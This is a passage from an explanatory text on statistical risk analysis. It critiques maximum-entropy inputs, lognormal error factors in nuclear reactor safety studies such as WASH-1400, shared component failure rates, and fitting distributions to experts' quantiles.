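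The first trial covered 29 variables. By his table, the rule justified stepped uniforms for 18 of them and plain uniforms for three more. One exception was the solubility of the radioactive elements in the waste rooms, which got a log-uniform distribution because the scientist responsible had asked for it. If the scientist had supplied only the endpoints, the rule would have produced a uniform distribution, with most of its probability near the top of any wide range.

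Environmental analysts have had alternatives to maximum entropy. *Whereof one cannot speak*, by Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya, describes it as one of several ways to supply missing inputs, alongside libraries of distributions fitted to data and default shapes such as the triangle. EPA allows the triangle, among other simple shapes, for rough screening, so an analyst who follows its guidance may choose a triangle where maximum entropy would give a different distribution from the same facts.

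Any of these methods can go wrong if the expert and the analyst mean different things by the same word. When Tierney and his colleagues met the scientists in New Mexico's waste project, some of the scientists were confused about the measures that describe a distribution. The maximum-entropy rule uses such numbers as exact constraints, so misreading one changes the resulting distribution. If a scientist gives a "best estimate" of 0.001 for a rate and the analyst treats it as the mean of an exponential, the chance of exceeding 0.01 is 0.005 percent. If the scientist meant the median, the chance under an exponential with that median is 0.1 percent, about twenty times as high.

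## Is the maximum-entropy distribution the right one to use?

The maximum-entropy rule produces a complete distribution from a few facts, but we need a further argument to justify believing that distribution. In Jaynes's standard example, an analyst knows only that a six-sided die has an average score of 4.5, compared with 3.5 for a fair die. The table shows the maximum-entropy distribution and two others with the same average.

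| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 5.4% | 7.9% | 11.4% | 16.5% | 24.0% | 34.7% |
| Weighted towards six | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Straight line | 2.4% | 8.1% | 13.8% | 19.5% | 25.2% | 31.0% |

### Adding nothing to the constraints

Jaynes first defended the maximum-entropy distribution by arguing that any other choice adds information the analyst doesn't have. The philosopher Jon Williamson (2023), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, quotes Jaynes's 1957 claim that the distribution is "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". The argument's premises are that analysts should assume nothing their evidence doesn't support and that entropy measures how little a distribution assumes.

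Few people would reject the first premise, but the second is doubtful. The maximum-entropy row makes a five about three times as likely as a two, while the "weighted towards six" row makes them equally likely. An average of 4.5 supports neither claim. The maximum-entropy row is less committal when ranked by entropy, but somebody who doubts that ranking needs a reason to accept it. For a continuous parameter, the ranking also depends on the reference measure.

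### Counting sequences

One reason to use the maximum-entropy distribution comes from counting the possible sequences of outcomes. Suppose somebody rolls the die 1,000 times and reports only that the average was 4.5. Many sequences of rolls have that average, and nearly all of them contain the six scores in roughly the maximum-entropy proportions.

The number of sequences with *n*₁ ones, *n*₂ twos and so on is 1,000!/(*n*₁! *n*₂! … *n*₆!). For a long run of *N* rolls, this number grows roughly as e^(*NH*), where *H* is the entropy of the proportions. The maximum-entropy row has an entropy of 1.614 and the "weighted towards six" row has 1.498. Over 1,000 rolls, that difference gives the maximum-entropy row about 10⁵⁰ times as many sequences.

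The mathematics is sound, but counting sequences gives probabilities only if every sequence was equally likely before the average was reported, as with a fair die. A fair die has less than 1 chance in 10⁷⁷ of averaging 4.5 or more over 1,000 rolls, so the reported average is overwhelming evidence that the die is loaded and that some sequences were more likely than others. Someone who suspects a lead weight opposite the six could sensibly prefer the second row, however few sequences match it.

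Jaynes tested the rule on data from a real die, which the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf had rolled 20,000 times in the nineteenth century. The average roll was 3.598. The rule predicts from that average alone that threes and fours should make up 33.3 percent of the rolls. They made up 28.7 percent, and the gap is far too large to be chance. Jaynes argued that the failure was useful because it revealed a missing constraint. He traced it to the die being slightly too long between its three and four faces.

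That is a good answer when there are 20,000 rolls to compare with the prediction, but an analyst estimating an unknown accident rate usually has no data that could reveal a missing constraint.

### The consistency axioms

Shore and Johnson (1980) took a more abstract approach. They asked which methods of inference give the same answer when an analyst can take the same information into account in different ways. Their axioms, which *Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data and incorrect updating* (2018) summarizes, require a method to:

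- give a unique answer;
- give the same answer in any coordinate system;
- give the same answer whether the analyst treats a subset of the possibilities separately or together with the rest;
- give the same answer whether the analyst treats independent systems, with independent constraints, separately or together.

Shore and Johnson argued that only maximum entropy, or its version with a reference measure, satisfies all four axioms. The axioms don't determine which reference measure to start from. According to *Comment on “Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data”* (2019), later versions often add a fifth axiom, which requires a uniform answer when there is no prior information. Applying that axiom to a continuous parameter requires first choosing the scale on which the distribution is uniform, which is the cube factory problem.

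*Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* (Uffink, 1997) reviews the proofs and concludes that they are flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. It shows that a wider family of rules meets the reasonable part of the requirements. These rules maximize a Rényi entropy, ln(*p*₁^α + *p*₂^α + …)/(1 − α), which approaches the ordinary entropy as α approaches 1. With α = 2, the rule picks the distribution with the smallest sum of squared probabilities. For the die, this distribution is in the "straight line" row, where a one is less than half as likely as under ordinary maximum entropy.

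Much of the dispute concerns the last of the four axioms. For example, suppose two safety pumps each have a 1 percent chance of failing when needed, and the analyst does not know whether they tend to fail together. Maximizing ordinary entropy treats the failures as independent, which puts the chance of losing both pumps at 1 in 10,000. But if the pumps fail only when a flood stops both, the chance is 1 in 100.

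It is reasonable to require that an analyst who knows the pumps are independent get the same answer by treating them separately or together. The Rényi rules meet this requirement because the Rényi entropy of two independent systems is the sum of their separate entropies. The axiom singles out ordinary entropy only if it also requires the pumps to be treated as independent when the analyst merely knows of no connection between them. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2025) similarly criticizes the axioms' "strong system independence", which it says strongly correlated systems often violate. Shared causes of failure are common enough in engineering that independence is a poor default assumption.

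### Protection against the worst case

Williamson prefers an argument based on losses. Suppose a forecaster states probabilities for the six scores and then loses −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the score that comes up. The loss is zero if the forecaster was certain of that score and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. An opponent may choose any die whose average score is 4.5, and the forecaster wants to keep the worst expected loss as small as possible.

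Under the maximum-entropy forecast, each extra point rolled reduces the loss by the same amount, so the expected loss depends only on the average score. It is 1.61 for every die the opponent could choose, and no forecast has a lower worst case. Against the "straight line" forecast, the opponent can raise the expected loss to 1.94 with a die that shows only ones and sixes. Against the forecast weighted towards six, a die that shows only fours and fives raises it to 2.30.

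The result depends on using a logarithmic loss, which Williamson derives from several conditions. The loss must be zero for full belief in the truth, rise as that belief falls, and depend only on the probability given to what actually happened. It must also add up across independent questions and stay the same however the analyst divides up the possibilities. He offers this loss as a default for someone who doesn't yet know what decisions the probabilities will guide.

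The plant's owners do know, because they are deciding whether to buy the $20 million safety system. If they want protection against the worst case in dollars, an expected loss of $100 million a year, they should buy it. But under the maximum-entropy distribution with a reference measure of 1/*x*, the expected loss is only $10.9 million, so they would not buy it. Minimizing the worst logarithmic loss therefore doesn't guarantee protection against the worst loss in dollars.

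### Conflict with Bayesian conditioning

The philosopher Abner Shimony found that maximum entropy can disagree with Bayesian conditioning, which updates probabilities by Bayes' theorem once an event is known to have happened. His example has three possible outcomes, like the repair that costs $1 million, $2 million or $3 million. Before anyone knows the average cost, maximum entropy gives each outcome a probability of 1/3. If the analyst then learns that the average is $1.5 million, the probability of the middle cost falls to 27 percent. It falls for any average other than $2 million, whether higher or lower.

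Under Bayes' theorem, the probability someone has before learning a fact must equal the average of the probabilities they might have afterwards, weighted by how likely each one is. Numbers that are all below 1/3 cannot average 1/3. The two methods can therefore agree only if the analyst was certain from the start that the average cost was $2 million.

Jaynes thought maximum entropy should be used to set a starting distribution from facts about averages, and Bayes' theorem to update it with observations. On this view, an average cost is a constraint on the probabilities, and it is a mistake to treat it as an event with its own probability. This removes the formal contradiction, but people are often uncertain about an average before they learn it, and Bayesian statisticians routinely assign probabilities to such quantities.

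Williamson (2009), in *Objective Bayesianism, Bayesian conditionalisation and voluntarism*, draws the opposite conclusion from most critics. Where the methods disagree, he rejects conditioning. He discusses a case from the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld:

1. An analyst knows that a die's expected score is 3.5. Maximum entropy gives each face a probability of 1/6.
2. The analyst learns that the latest roll was even. Conditioning gives two, four and six a probability of 1/3 each, and the expected score becomes 4.
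3. If the analyst instead maximizes entropy again, with the expected score still fixed at 3.5, the probabilities are 47, 32 and 22 percent.

The third step looks wrong for an ordinary die, because learning that a roll was even is no reason to favor a two over a six. Williamson replies that if the mean of 3.5 still constrains beliefs after the roll, conditioning must be wrong because it violates that constraint. If the constraint no longer applies, the analyst should drop it, and maximum entropy then gives each even number a probability of 1/3. This reply is consistent, but it requires the analyst to work out which constraints still apply before using maximum entropy. For a die, 3.5 is the long-run average, and it stops applying to a particular roll once someone has partial information about the result, which Bayes' theorem accounts for without a separate decision.

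In Williamson's better examples, the starting beliefs were badly chosen. In one, someone gives Peterson, a Scandinavian, a 20 percent chance of being Swedish, and then learns that 80 percent of Scandinavians are Swedes. With the other starting probabilities in the example, conditioning raises the chance only to 50 percent, while maximum entropy subject to the new fact gives 80 percent. A Bayesian can answer that a sensible person would have started with better conditional probabilities, but Williamson points out that the subjectivist theory does not require this.

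Critics also argue that maximum entropy prevents learning from experience. With no constraints, it gives equal probability to every possible sequence of results from 101 valve tests. Conditioning on 100 tests without a failure then still leaves a 50 percent chance of failure on the next one. Williamson discusses the same problem using black ravens. He replies that 100 such observations rule out some sequences and also impose a new constraint, that the next observation will very probably be the same. He leaves it to statistical methods such as confidence intervals to determine how probable, which is what an analyst needs to know about a valve with a short test record.

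There is also an argument that anyone who plans to update in some way other than conditioning will accept a series of bets that loses money whatever happens. Williamson accepts the argument's logic but denies that it favors conditioning, because he thinks that in some situations a bookmaker could guarantee a loss for anyone who changes their beliefs at all.

### When the constraints are guesses

A more practical problem is that risk analysts seldom know a mean or a variance exactly. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, observes that evidence usually arrives as data, and that somebody has to choose a rule for turning the data into constraints. The usual rule sets the expected value equal to the observed average, but others are possible. Uffink finds Jaynes's argument for the usual rule unsatisfactory and shows that the choice of rule is crucial to whether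 maximum entropy conflicts with conditioning.

If the average repair cost of $1.5 million comes from only four repairs, the long-run average could easily be $1.15 million or $1.85 million. The maximum-entropy rule gives a 12 percent chance of a $3 million repair if the long-run average is $1.5 million, 1.6 percent if it is $1.15 million, and 26 percent if it is $1.85 million.

When analysts enter a range for the mean to express doubt about it, the maximum-entropy rule still selects a single value, the one that allows the most entropy. If engineers say only that the mean of a positive accident rate is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year, the rule with a flat reference measure gives an exponential distribution with a mean of exactly 1 in 1,000. The entropy of an exponential with mean *m* is 1 + ln *m*, so the highest mean in the range gives the most entropy. The calculation then uses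 that mean as if the engineers had been sure of it.

Williamson's version has the same feature. If it rains after between 70 and 80 percent of days like today, he recommends a 70 percent belief in rain tomorrow, because that is the value in the range closest to an even chance. He makes an exception if the range is a confidence interval, because the evidence then arguably makes 75 percent the most plausible value. That is sensible, but again a statistical judgment about the evidence determines the answer before maximum entropy is applied.

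### Inputs, outputs and sums

The rule can also give different answers depending on whether the analyst applies it to a model's inputs or to its output. Suppose a project's total delay is the sum of two delays, and the analyst knows only that each is between 0 and 1 year. Maximum entropy with a flat measure makes the two delays independent and uniform. Their sum then has a triangular distribution, which peaks at 1 year and falls to zero at 0 and 2. If the analyst instead applies the rule directly to the total, knowing only that it is between 0 and 2 years, the total has a uniform distribution.

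The triangular distribution gives a 2 percent chance that the total exceeds 1.8 years, and the uniform gives 10 percent. The triangular probability is lower because a total near 2 years requires both delays to be near their maximum, while many combinations of the two delays produce a total near 1 year.

The effect becomes extreme with more inputs. The table shows the average of several unknown quantities, each independent and uniform from 0 to 1.

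| Number of inputs | Central 90% range of the average | Chance that the average exceeds 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 to 0.95 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.16 to 0.84 | 2% |
| 12 | 0.36 to 0.64 | 1 in 54 million |
| 100 | 0.45 to 0.55 | about 1 in 10⁵⁸ |

If an analyst knows only that each of a hundred quantities lies between 0 and 1, the maximum-entropy distribution treats them as independent and uniform, which makes it almost certain that their average is close to a half. A detailed model with many poorly understood inputs can therefore look more precise than a simple model with few.

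A defender can reply that the rule does not contradict itself, because an analyst who knows that the total has two parts knows more than one who has only its bounds. Two dice, for example, total seven more often than twelve. The reply works if the parts are unrelated. But if one shortage of skilled staff would lengthen every stage of a project, the delays rise and fall together, and the average of a hundred delays may be as uncertain as any one of them. The analyst in this example has no evidence about whether the parts are related. The narrow range in the last row comes from assuming independence, which also made the loss of both pumps look so unlikely.

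### A single distribution or none

Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya object to treating unknown probabilities as equal. When an analyst knows only a parameter's minimum and maximum, the uniform distribution is one of infinitely many that fit, and they see no evidence or argument for choosing it.

Knowing the mean narrows the choice of distribution only slightly. Suppose the yearly accident probability lies between 1 in a million and 1 in a hundred, with a mean of 0.001. Maximum entropy with a flat measure gives a 0.7 percent chance that the accident probability is 0.005 or more. But a distribution with 20 percent of its probability at 0.005 and the rest at the bottom of the range has almost exactly the same mean. The two bounds and the mean are therefore compatible with any chance from zero to about 20 percent that the accident probability is 0.005 or more.

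To see how much this matters in a calculation, Ferson and colleagues added four independent quantities, assuming a different kind of partial knowledge about each. The first had a lognormal distribution, with a mean between 0.5 and 0.6 and a standard deviation between 0.05 and 0.1. They specified only a minimum of 0, a maximum of 0.4 and a most likely value of 0.3 for the second. The third lay between 0 and 1, with six measurements available, and the fourth was uniform from 0 to 1. The researchers compared the sum calculated from maximum-entropy inputs with every sum the stated facts allowed.

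The mean of the sum could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.3, and extreme values could be much more likely than the maximum-entropy calculation indicated. Ferson and colleagues thought the overall uncertainty was surprisingly small given how loosely they had specified the inputs, and they warned that the tails might not always behave this way. To address the problem, they carry upper and lower bounds on the probabilities through the calculation instead of a single distribution for each input.

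They also concede that maximum entropy is the optimal way to represent ignorance in a single distribution, but they deny that a single distribution can represent it fully. Williamson objects that giving up single distributions often leads to conclusions that are too weak, sometimes only that a probability lies between 0 and 1. The plant's owners still have to decide whether to buy the safety system, and a regulator has to decide whether to license the plant.

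The owners need only the mean to compare their expected loss with the price of the safety system. A regulator who allows at most a 1 percent chance that the yearly probability is 0.005 or more also needs the shape of the distribution. The plant passes under the maximum-entropy distribution but would fail by a wide margin under other distributions with the same bounds and mean, so the result depends on a shape that no engineer reported.

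## Lognormal error factors in nuclear risk assessment

In the 1970s, nuclear engineers first calculated in detail how often a reactor core might melt. Their models needed failure rates for many kinds of pumps, valves and switches, but for most of these they had only a rough range. They adopted the convention of treating each range as the middle 90 percent of a lognormal distribution.

Analysts describe the width of a lognormal distribution by its error factor (EF), which is the 95th percentile divided by the median. It also equals the median divided by the 5th percentile, because the logarithm of a lognormal variable follows a symmetric bell curve. If a valve's failure rate has a median of 1 per million hours and an EF of 10, there is a 90 percent chance that the rate is between 0.1 and 10 per million hours.

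### The Reactor Safety Study

The NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, usually known by its report number, WASH-1400, in October 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *PRA Procedures Guide* (1983) describes it as the first major use of probabilistic risk assessment for nuclear plants. One of the study's appendices, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure Data* (1975), explains how the analysts chose their input distributions:

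1. For each type of component, they collected failure rates from military, space, industrial and nuclear sources.
2. They plotted these rates, decided how much weight each deserved, and drew a range that covered about 90 percent of them.
3. They rounded each endpoint to 1 or 3 times a power of ten.
4. They treated the endpoints as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal. A lognormal has two parameters, so two percentiles determine it completely.

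For example, they judged that an emergency diesel generator fails to start between 1 time in 100 and 1 time in 10. The median is then √(0.01 × 0.1), or about 0.032, the error factor is 3.2, and the mean is 0.040.

The analysts chose this procedure mostly for practical reasons. Their sources agreed only to within one or two orders of magnitude, so most of the ranges were about that wide. The analysts thought this was precise enough because they wanted the final risk only to the nearest order of magnitude. They also reported that it made little difference if a range meant to cover 90 percent of the probability actually covered 85 or 95 percent. For a range two orders of magnitude wide, the mean would then be 3.6 or 2.0 times the median instead of 2.7, which is a small change compared with an order of magnitude.

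The study gave less justification for the lognormal shape. The lognormal suited repair times because its long right tail allows for repairs that take much longer than usual. For failure rates, the appendix compares the lognormals with the raw data but warns that they may not be the best fit, because they express the analysts' assessment. Regulatory staff at the Atomic Energy Commission (1974), the NRC's predecessor, had remarked in their review of a draft that many people find the lognormal intuitively satisfying, and had asked for a fuller discussion based as far as possible on reliability data.

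The study's results were meant to apply to 100 reactors, so the bounds reflected real differences between plants as well as imprecise data. The analysts had reviewed 303 relevant failures at 17 plants during 1972, and they wrote that better nuclear records could have narrowed the ranges. They treated each distribution as describing a population of plants, but said that a reader could also treat it as a Bayesian prior.

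### What the error factor does to the mean

The 95th percentile of a bell curve is 1.645 standard deviations above its centre. If σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the rate, then ln(EF) = 1.645σ, and the two formulas that analysts need are

σ = ln(EF)/1.645

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

The last column of the table applies them to the $10 billion accident, with a median yearly probability of 1 in 10,000.

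| Error factor | σ | Mean ÷ median | Chance that the value is below the mean | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.25 | 63% | $1.2 million |
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.7 | 76% | $2.7 million |
| 30 | 2.07 | 8.5 | 85% | $8.5 million |
| 100 | 2.80 | 50 | 92% | $50 million |

Once an analyst has fixed the median, the error factor determines the mean. The plant's owners should buy the $20 million safety system if the error factor is above about 56, and reject it otherwise. But analysts often choose the error factor by convention. Britton and colleagues describe rules of thumb in aerospace that assign an error factor based on how closely the source of the data matches the intended use. An analyst who follows such a rule may settle the owners' decision without any evidence about how uncertain the accident probability is.

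A large error factor also makes the mean depend heavily on the upper tail. At an error factor of 100, half of the mean comes from the top 0.26 percent of the distribution, which for the accident means yearly probabilities above about 1 in 4. An engineer who gave a 90 percent range of 1 in a million to 1 in a hundred probably never considered whether such values were possible. The lognormal also assigns a 1 in 2,000 chance to yearly probabilities above 1, and these impossible values supply 31 percent of the mean. Resetting them to 1 lowers the expected loss from $50 million to about $40 million. A log-uniform distribution with the engineer's two numbers as hard endpoints gives an expected loss of $10.9 million.

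Lowering the bottom of the range can also raise the mean of a lognormal distribution, whereas it always reduces the mean of a log-uniform one. A lower 5th percentile reduces the lognormal's median but also widens the distribution, which lengthens its upper tail. For a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the lognormal mean is 0.0027. Dropping the bottom to 1 in 100,000 raises the mean slightly, to 0.0029, though the only new judgment is that the probability might be smaller. Lowering the bottom reduces the mean until the top of the range is about 224 times the bottom, and raises it beyond that point.

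Some analysts hold the mean fixed and change the error factor, which moves the median. If a component has a mean of 50 failures per million hours, raising the error factor from 3 to 9 lowers the median from 40 to 20. Britton and colleagues compared a proven design with a redundant one whose parts were less reliable, and found that whether the mean or the median was held fixed could be pivotal. They recommend fixing the median by default and plotting the resulting curve to check that it is believable.

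Treating the original number as the median by default is sensible if it was someone's estimate of a typical rate. But if it came from dividing the total failures of many components by their total operating hours, it estimates the mean. Treating it as the median would then make the mean 2.7 times too high at an error factor of 10.

The Atomic Energy Commission's staff criticized the draft of WASH-1400 for using medians instead of means for the probabilities of accident sequences, which they thought made the results too optimistic by about a factor of two. A lognormal distribution has a mean twice its median when its error factor is about 7, which is consistent with the width of the study's ranges.

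### The Lewis review

In 1977 the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the finished study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) concluded in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the error bounds on the study's accident probabilities were in general "greatly understated". They couldn't say by how much, or whether the probabilities themselves were too high or too low.

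They gave several reasons. The study often had too little data on which to base its input distributions. It did not carry uncertainties consistently through the calculation, used some incorrect statistical methods, and could not adequately quantify common-cause failures. Its estimates were pushed up because it gave no credit for operators' ability to improvise during an accident and because regulatory caution had influenced its choice of uncertain parameters.

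The mean of a lognormal depends on its error factor, so the review's criticism of the bounds also cast doubt on any expected loss calculated from them.

Critics of the study and its defenders in the nuclear industry agreed that its ranges were probably too narrow, as ranges based on expert judgment often are, but they disagreed about how much. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's mean was most likely too high by a factor of 12, but also that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400* (1981), an article in *Nuclear Technology*, cites an industry report that the bounds were perhaps understated, though not necessarily "greatly".

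The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) replied in its *NRC Statement on Risk Assessment and the Reactor Safety Study Report* (1979). It withdrew any past endorsement of the study's executive summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate, but it did not abandon the method. Lewis and colleagues had called the study's basic approach sound, and they wanted regulators to use it more widely where they had adequate data or enough expertise to supply credible subjective probabilities. Where the data were inadequate, they advised analysts to state the limits of their knowledge and calculate only bounds, without pressure to quantify what could not be quantified.

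### Components that share an unknown rate

Reactors have backup equipment so that one failure does not cause an accident. Suppose a plant has two identical pumps, either of which can cool the core. There is a 90 percent chance that this model of pump never fails to start, and a 10 percent chance that it fails 1 time in 100. Each pump therefore has a mean failure probability of 1 in 1,000.

There is a 10 percent chance that the pump model is a bad one, in which case both pumps are bad and fail together 1 time in 10,000. The probability that both pumps fail is therefore 1 in 100,000, ten times higher than the 1 in a million obtained by squaring the single-pump probability of 1 in 1,000.

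If two pumps share an unknown failure probability with a lognormal distribution, the chance that both fail is the mean of that probability's square, which is e^(σ²) times the square of its mean. For three pumps, the factor is e^(3σ²).

| Error factor | Two components | Three components |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 357 |

A Monte Carlo calculation should draw one failure probability and use it for both pumps. Drawing a separate value for each would imply that learning one pump was unreliable reveals nothing about the other.

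WASH-1400 tested the effect by analyzing some systems with and without a shared rate for all components of the same type. Sharing a rate generally widened the bounds on the system's failure probability and barely moved its median. For the system that recirculates cooling water at high pressure, the lower bound fell by about half and the upper bound nearly doubled, while the median stayed the same. WASH-1400 concluded that the effect was not very large, partly because single failures, human error and maintenance dominated many of the systems.

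Their use of medians may also have made the effect look smaller. If two pumps each have a failure probability with an error factor of 10, the median probability that both fail is the same whether or not they share a rate. But sharing a rate raises the error factor of that probability from 26 to 100 and its mean sevenfold.

Sharing a rate is different from sharing a cause of failure, such as a flood that stops both pumps at once. In the calculation above, the pumps still fail independently of each other once their failure probability is known. The Atomic Energy Commission's staff made this distinction when they reviewed the draft, and asked for the study to include related failures caused by errors in design and manufacturing.

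Whether components share a rate depends on what the input distribution describes. If it describes uncertainty about the rate for a type of pump, all pumps of that type share one unknown value. If it describes differences between plants, only pumps in the same plant share a value. If it describes differences between individual pumps, each pump should have its own draw. WASH-1400's ranges combined several of these sources of spread, so analysts could not determine from the study's data exactly how much of the uncertainty was shared. Nuclear analysts now call the correlation created by a shared unknown rate the state-of-knowledge correlation, and under NRC guidance they should account for it when it could matter.

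### Probabilities above 1

The lognormal has no upper limit, which rarely causes trouble for a failure rate but can produce impossible values above 1 for a probability. The problem is worst for human errors, because people under pressure make mistakes often. WASH-1400 put the general error rate at 0.2 to 0.3 for operators under very high stress, when dangerous events are happening quickly.

Suppose an analyst gives such an error a median probability of 0.3 and an error factor of 5. The 95th percentile is then 1.5, and about 11 percent of the distribution lies above 1. The analyst has to do something about these values, and the choice affects the answer:

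| Treatment of values above 1 | Mean probability of error |
|---|---|
| Leave them in | 0.48 |
| Reset them to 1 | 0.40 |
| Discard them and draw again | 0.33 |

A lognormal distribution can give error probabilities above 1, and human-error methods handle this in different ways. The handbook that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the NRC in 1983 supplies error factors but caps the upper bound at 1. SPAR-H, a later NRC-sponsored method, replaces the lognormal with a beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1.

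Switching to a beta distribution seems the better solution, because it produces no impossible values to repair. Its density is proportional to *p*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1), where *p* is the probability of error and the analyst chooses *a* and *b*. With *a* = 1/2 and *b* = 1, for example, the mean is 0.33, the median 0.25 and the 95th percentile 0.90.

### Gamma and beta distributions

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has since moved away from lognormals for much of its component data. Its *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (2007) covers about 50 types of component, mostly with data from 1998 to 2002. It notes that the lognormal used to be preferred, but it uses beta distributions for the probability of failure on demand and gamma distributions for failure rates. Its estimation methods come from Atwood, LaChance and colleagues' *Handbook of Parameter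 Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2003).

A gamma density for a rate λ is proportional to λ^(*a* − 1) × e^(−*b*λ) and has mean *a*/*b*. The gamma is easy to update. If a component has *n* failures in *t* hours, the analyst adds *n* to *a* and *t* to *b* to get another gamma. The beta works the same way for tests that a component either passes or fails. This is convenient for the NRC, which starts with a distribution for the whole industry and can update it with a particular plant's record.

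But the analyst may have only a mean and no good information about the spread. For this case, Corwin Atwood proposed the constrained noninformative prior. It applies maximum entropy with a known mean, using the Jeffreys prior as the reference measure. Fixing the mean multiplies the Jeffreys prior for a rate, 1/√λ, by a falling exponential:

*f*(λ) ∝ λ^(−1/2) × e^(−λ/(2*m*))

This is a gamma distribution with *a* = 1/2 and *b* = 1/(2*m*), where *m* is the mean. For a probability per demand, the exact distribution is harder to work with, so analysts approximate it with a beta distribution that has the same mean. When the mean is small, the beta's *a* is close to 1/2.

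The table compares the gamma version with a lognormal that has the same mean and an error factor of 10. The first three rows are in multiples of the mean.

| | Lognormal, EF 10 | Constrained noninformative prior |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.038 | 0.0039 |
| Median | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 95th percentile | 3.75 | 3.84 |
| Chance of exceeding ten times the mean | 0.95% | 0.16% |
| Factor for two components sharing a rate | 7.1 | 3 |
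| Factor for three components sharing a rate | 357 | 15 |

These distributions have nearly the same means and 95th percentiles, but the lognormal makes the failure of two identical backup components more than twice as likely, and the failure of three about 24 times as likely. The difference arises because these probabilities depend on the far upper tail.

The 5th percentiles differ by a factor of almost ten, which matters once data arrive. Suppose a pump has a mean failure rate of 0.001 per hour. Here is how that mean changes after two possible test records:

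| Evidence | Lognormal, EF 10 | Constrained noninformative prior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 9,500 hours, no failures | 0.000094 | 0.00005 |
| 500 hours, 5 failures | 0.0071 | 0.0055 |

A clean record lowers the estimate more under the gamma prior, which puts more probability on very low rates, while a bad record raises it more under the lognormal, which has a longer upper tail. In both cases the data move the mean a long way, because Atwood's prior carries only as much weight as half a failure in 500 hours and a plant's own experience soon outweighs it.

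Without such data, its shape is as much a convention as an error factor of 10. It puts the 95th percentile at 3.84 times the mean for every failure rate, however well engineers know the component. Anyone can reproduce it from the mean, and it is simple to update, but these advantages are not evidence that the true rate has a 5 percent chance of being more than 3.84 times the mean.

Risk assessments for US reactors now use gamma distributions for rates and beta distributions for probabilities, estimated from operating records where possible. This works less well for a rare event with no useful record, because Atwood's prior needs a mean and engineers are more likely to offer a typical value and a range. If an analyst enters an engineer's median as the mean, the resulting distribution has a median less than half the engineer's value.

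## Fitting a distribution to experts' quantiles

An analyst who can question an expert can ask for quantiles directly instead of guessing what a rough range means, as the nuclear analysts did when they treated one as the middle 90 percent of a distribution. Analysts usually ask for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, though some ask for the median and the quartiles (the 25th and 75th percentiles). For example, an engineer might say that the yearly probability of the $10 billion accident has a 5 percent chance of being below 1 in 10,000, an even chance of being below 1 in 1,000, and a 5 percent chance of being above 1 in 100. The analyst then passes a curve through these answers and uses it as the input distribution.

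Analysts ask experts for quantiles because describing a whole density is very hard. Gosling (2008), in *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions*, says nobody should expect an expert to report the density at even a single value. *Modelplasticity and Abductive Decision Making* (2022) cites a stronger claim by the statistician Robert Winkler, that experts have no "true" density to elicit, only one they accept for now. If so, the analyst partly invents the curve between and beyond the quantiles the expert gives.

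### Two curves through the same quantiles

Suppose the engineer gives only the 5th and 95th percentiles, 0.0001 and 0.01. The lognormal through them has a median of √(0.0001 × 0.01) = 0.001 and an error factor of 10, so its mean is 2.7 times the median, or about 0.0027.

A log-uniform distribution also fits both percentiles exactly. The percentiles are two orders of magnitude apart and 90 percent of the probability lies between them, so the full range must span 2/0.9 = 2.22 orders of magnitude. It runs from about 0.000077 to 0.0129, with a mean of about 0.0025.

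Both curves have a median of 0.001, so asking for the median wouldn't help to choose between them. The expected loss is $26.6 million a year under the lognormal and $25.1 million under the log-uniform, so the plant's owners would buy the $20 million safety system either way. But the lognormal puts about 0.05% of its probability above 0.1, and the log-uniform puts none there.

This tail matters more when several components share the unknown value. If the same distribution described the failure probability of three identical backup pumps, the chance that all three fail would be about 40 times higher under the lognormal, even with its impossible values above 1 reduced to 1.

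Gosling shows that the problem is just as bad with quartiles. His imaginary expert gives a median of 0 and quartiles of −0.6745 and 0.6745. A normal distribution fits these answers exactly, and so does a Cauchy distribution, which is also symmetric with a single peak but has much longer tails. The chance of a value above 4 is 0.003 percent under the normal and 5.3 percent under the Cauchy.

The analyst could also ask for the 10th and 90th percentiles. In Gosling's example, the expert gives −1.2816 and 1.2816, which match the normal. The original Cauchy puts only 85 percent of its probability below the upper value, so it does not match the new answers exactly. But Gosling notes that experts can often judge probabilities only to the nearest 5 percentage points. If each stated percentile could be wrong by 2.5 points and each value by 0.05, a slightly narrower Cauchy fits all five answers, and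 it still gives a 4 percent chance of a value above 4.

### When the third answer does not fit

A third quantile is more useful when it doesn't fit the curve. Suppose the engineer keeps the same 5th and 95th percentiles but gives a median of 0.003. The lognormal through the outer two answers has 78 percent of its probability below 0.003, but the engineer put 50 percent there. A lognormal can't match all three answers, so the analyst has to question the engineer again, accept an approximate fit or use a more flexible curve.

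The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) allows approximate fits. In its structured interviews and group discussion, experts first make their own judgments, then try to agree on one distribution with a facilitator's help. Experts can give quantiles or use the roulette method, placing counters in bins to show where they think the probability lies. *bayprior* (Penn, 2026) describes software that offers quantile matching and the roulette method for six families of curves, including the beta, gamma and lognormal.

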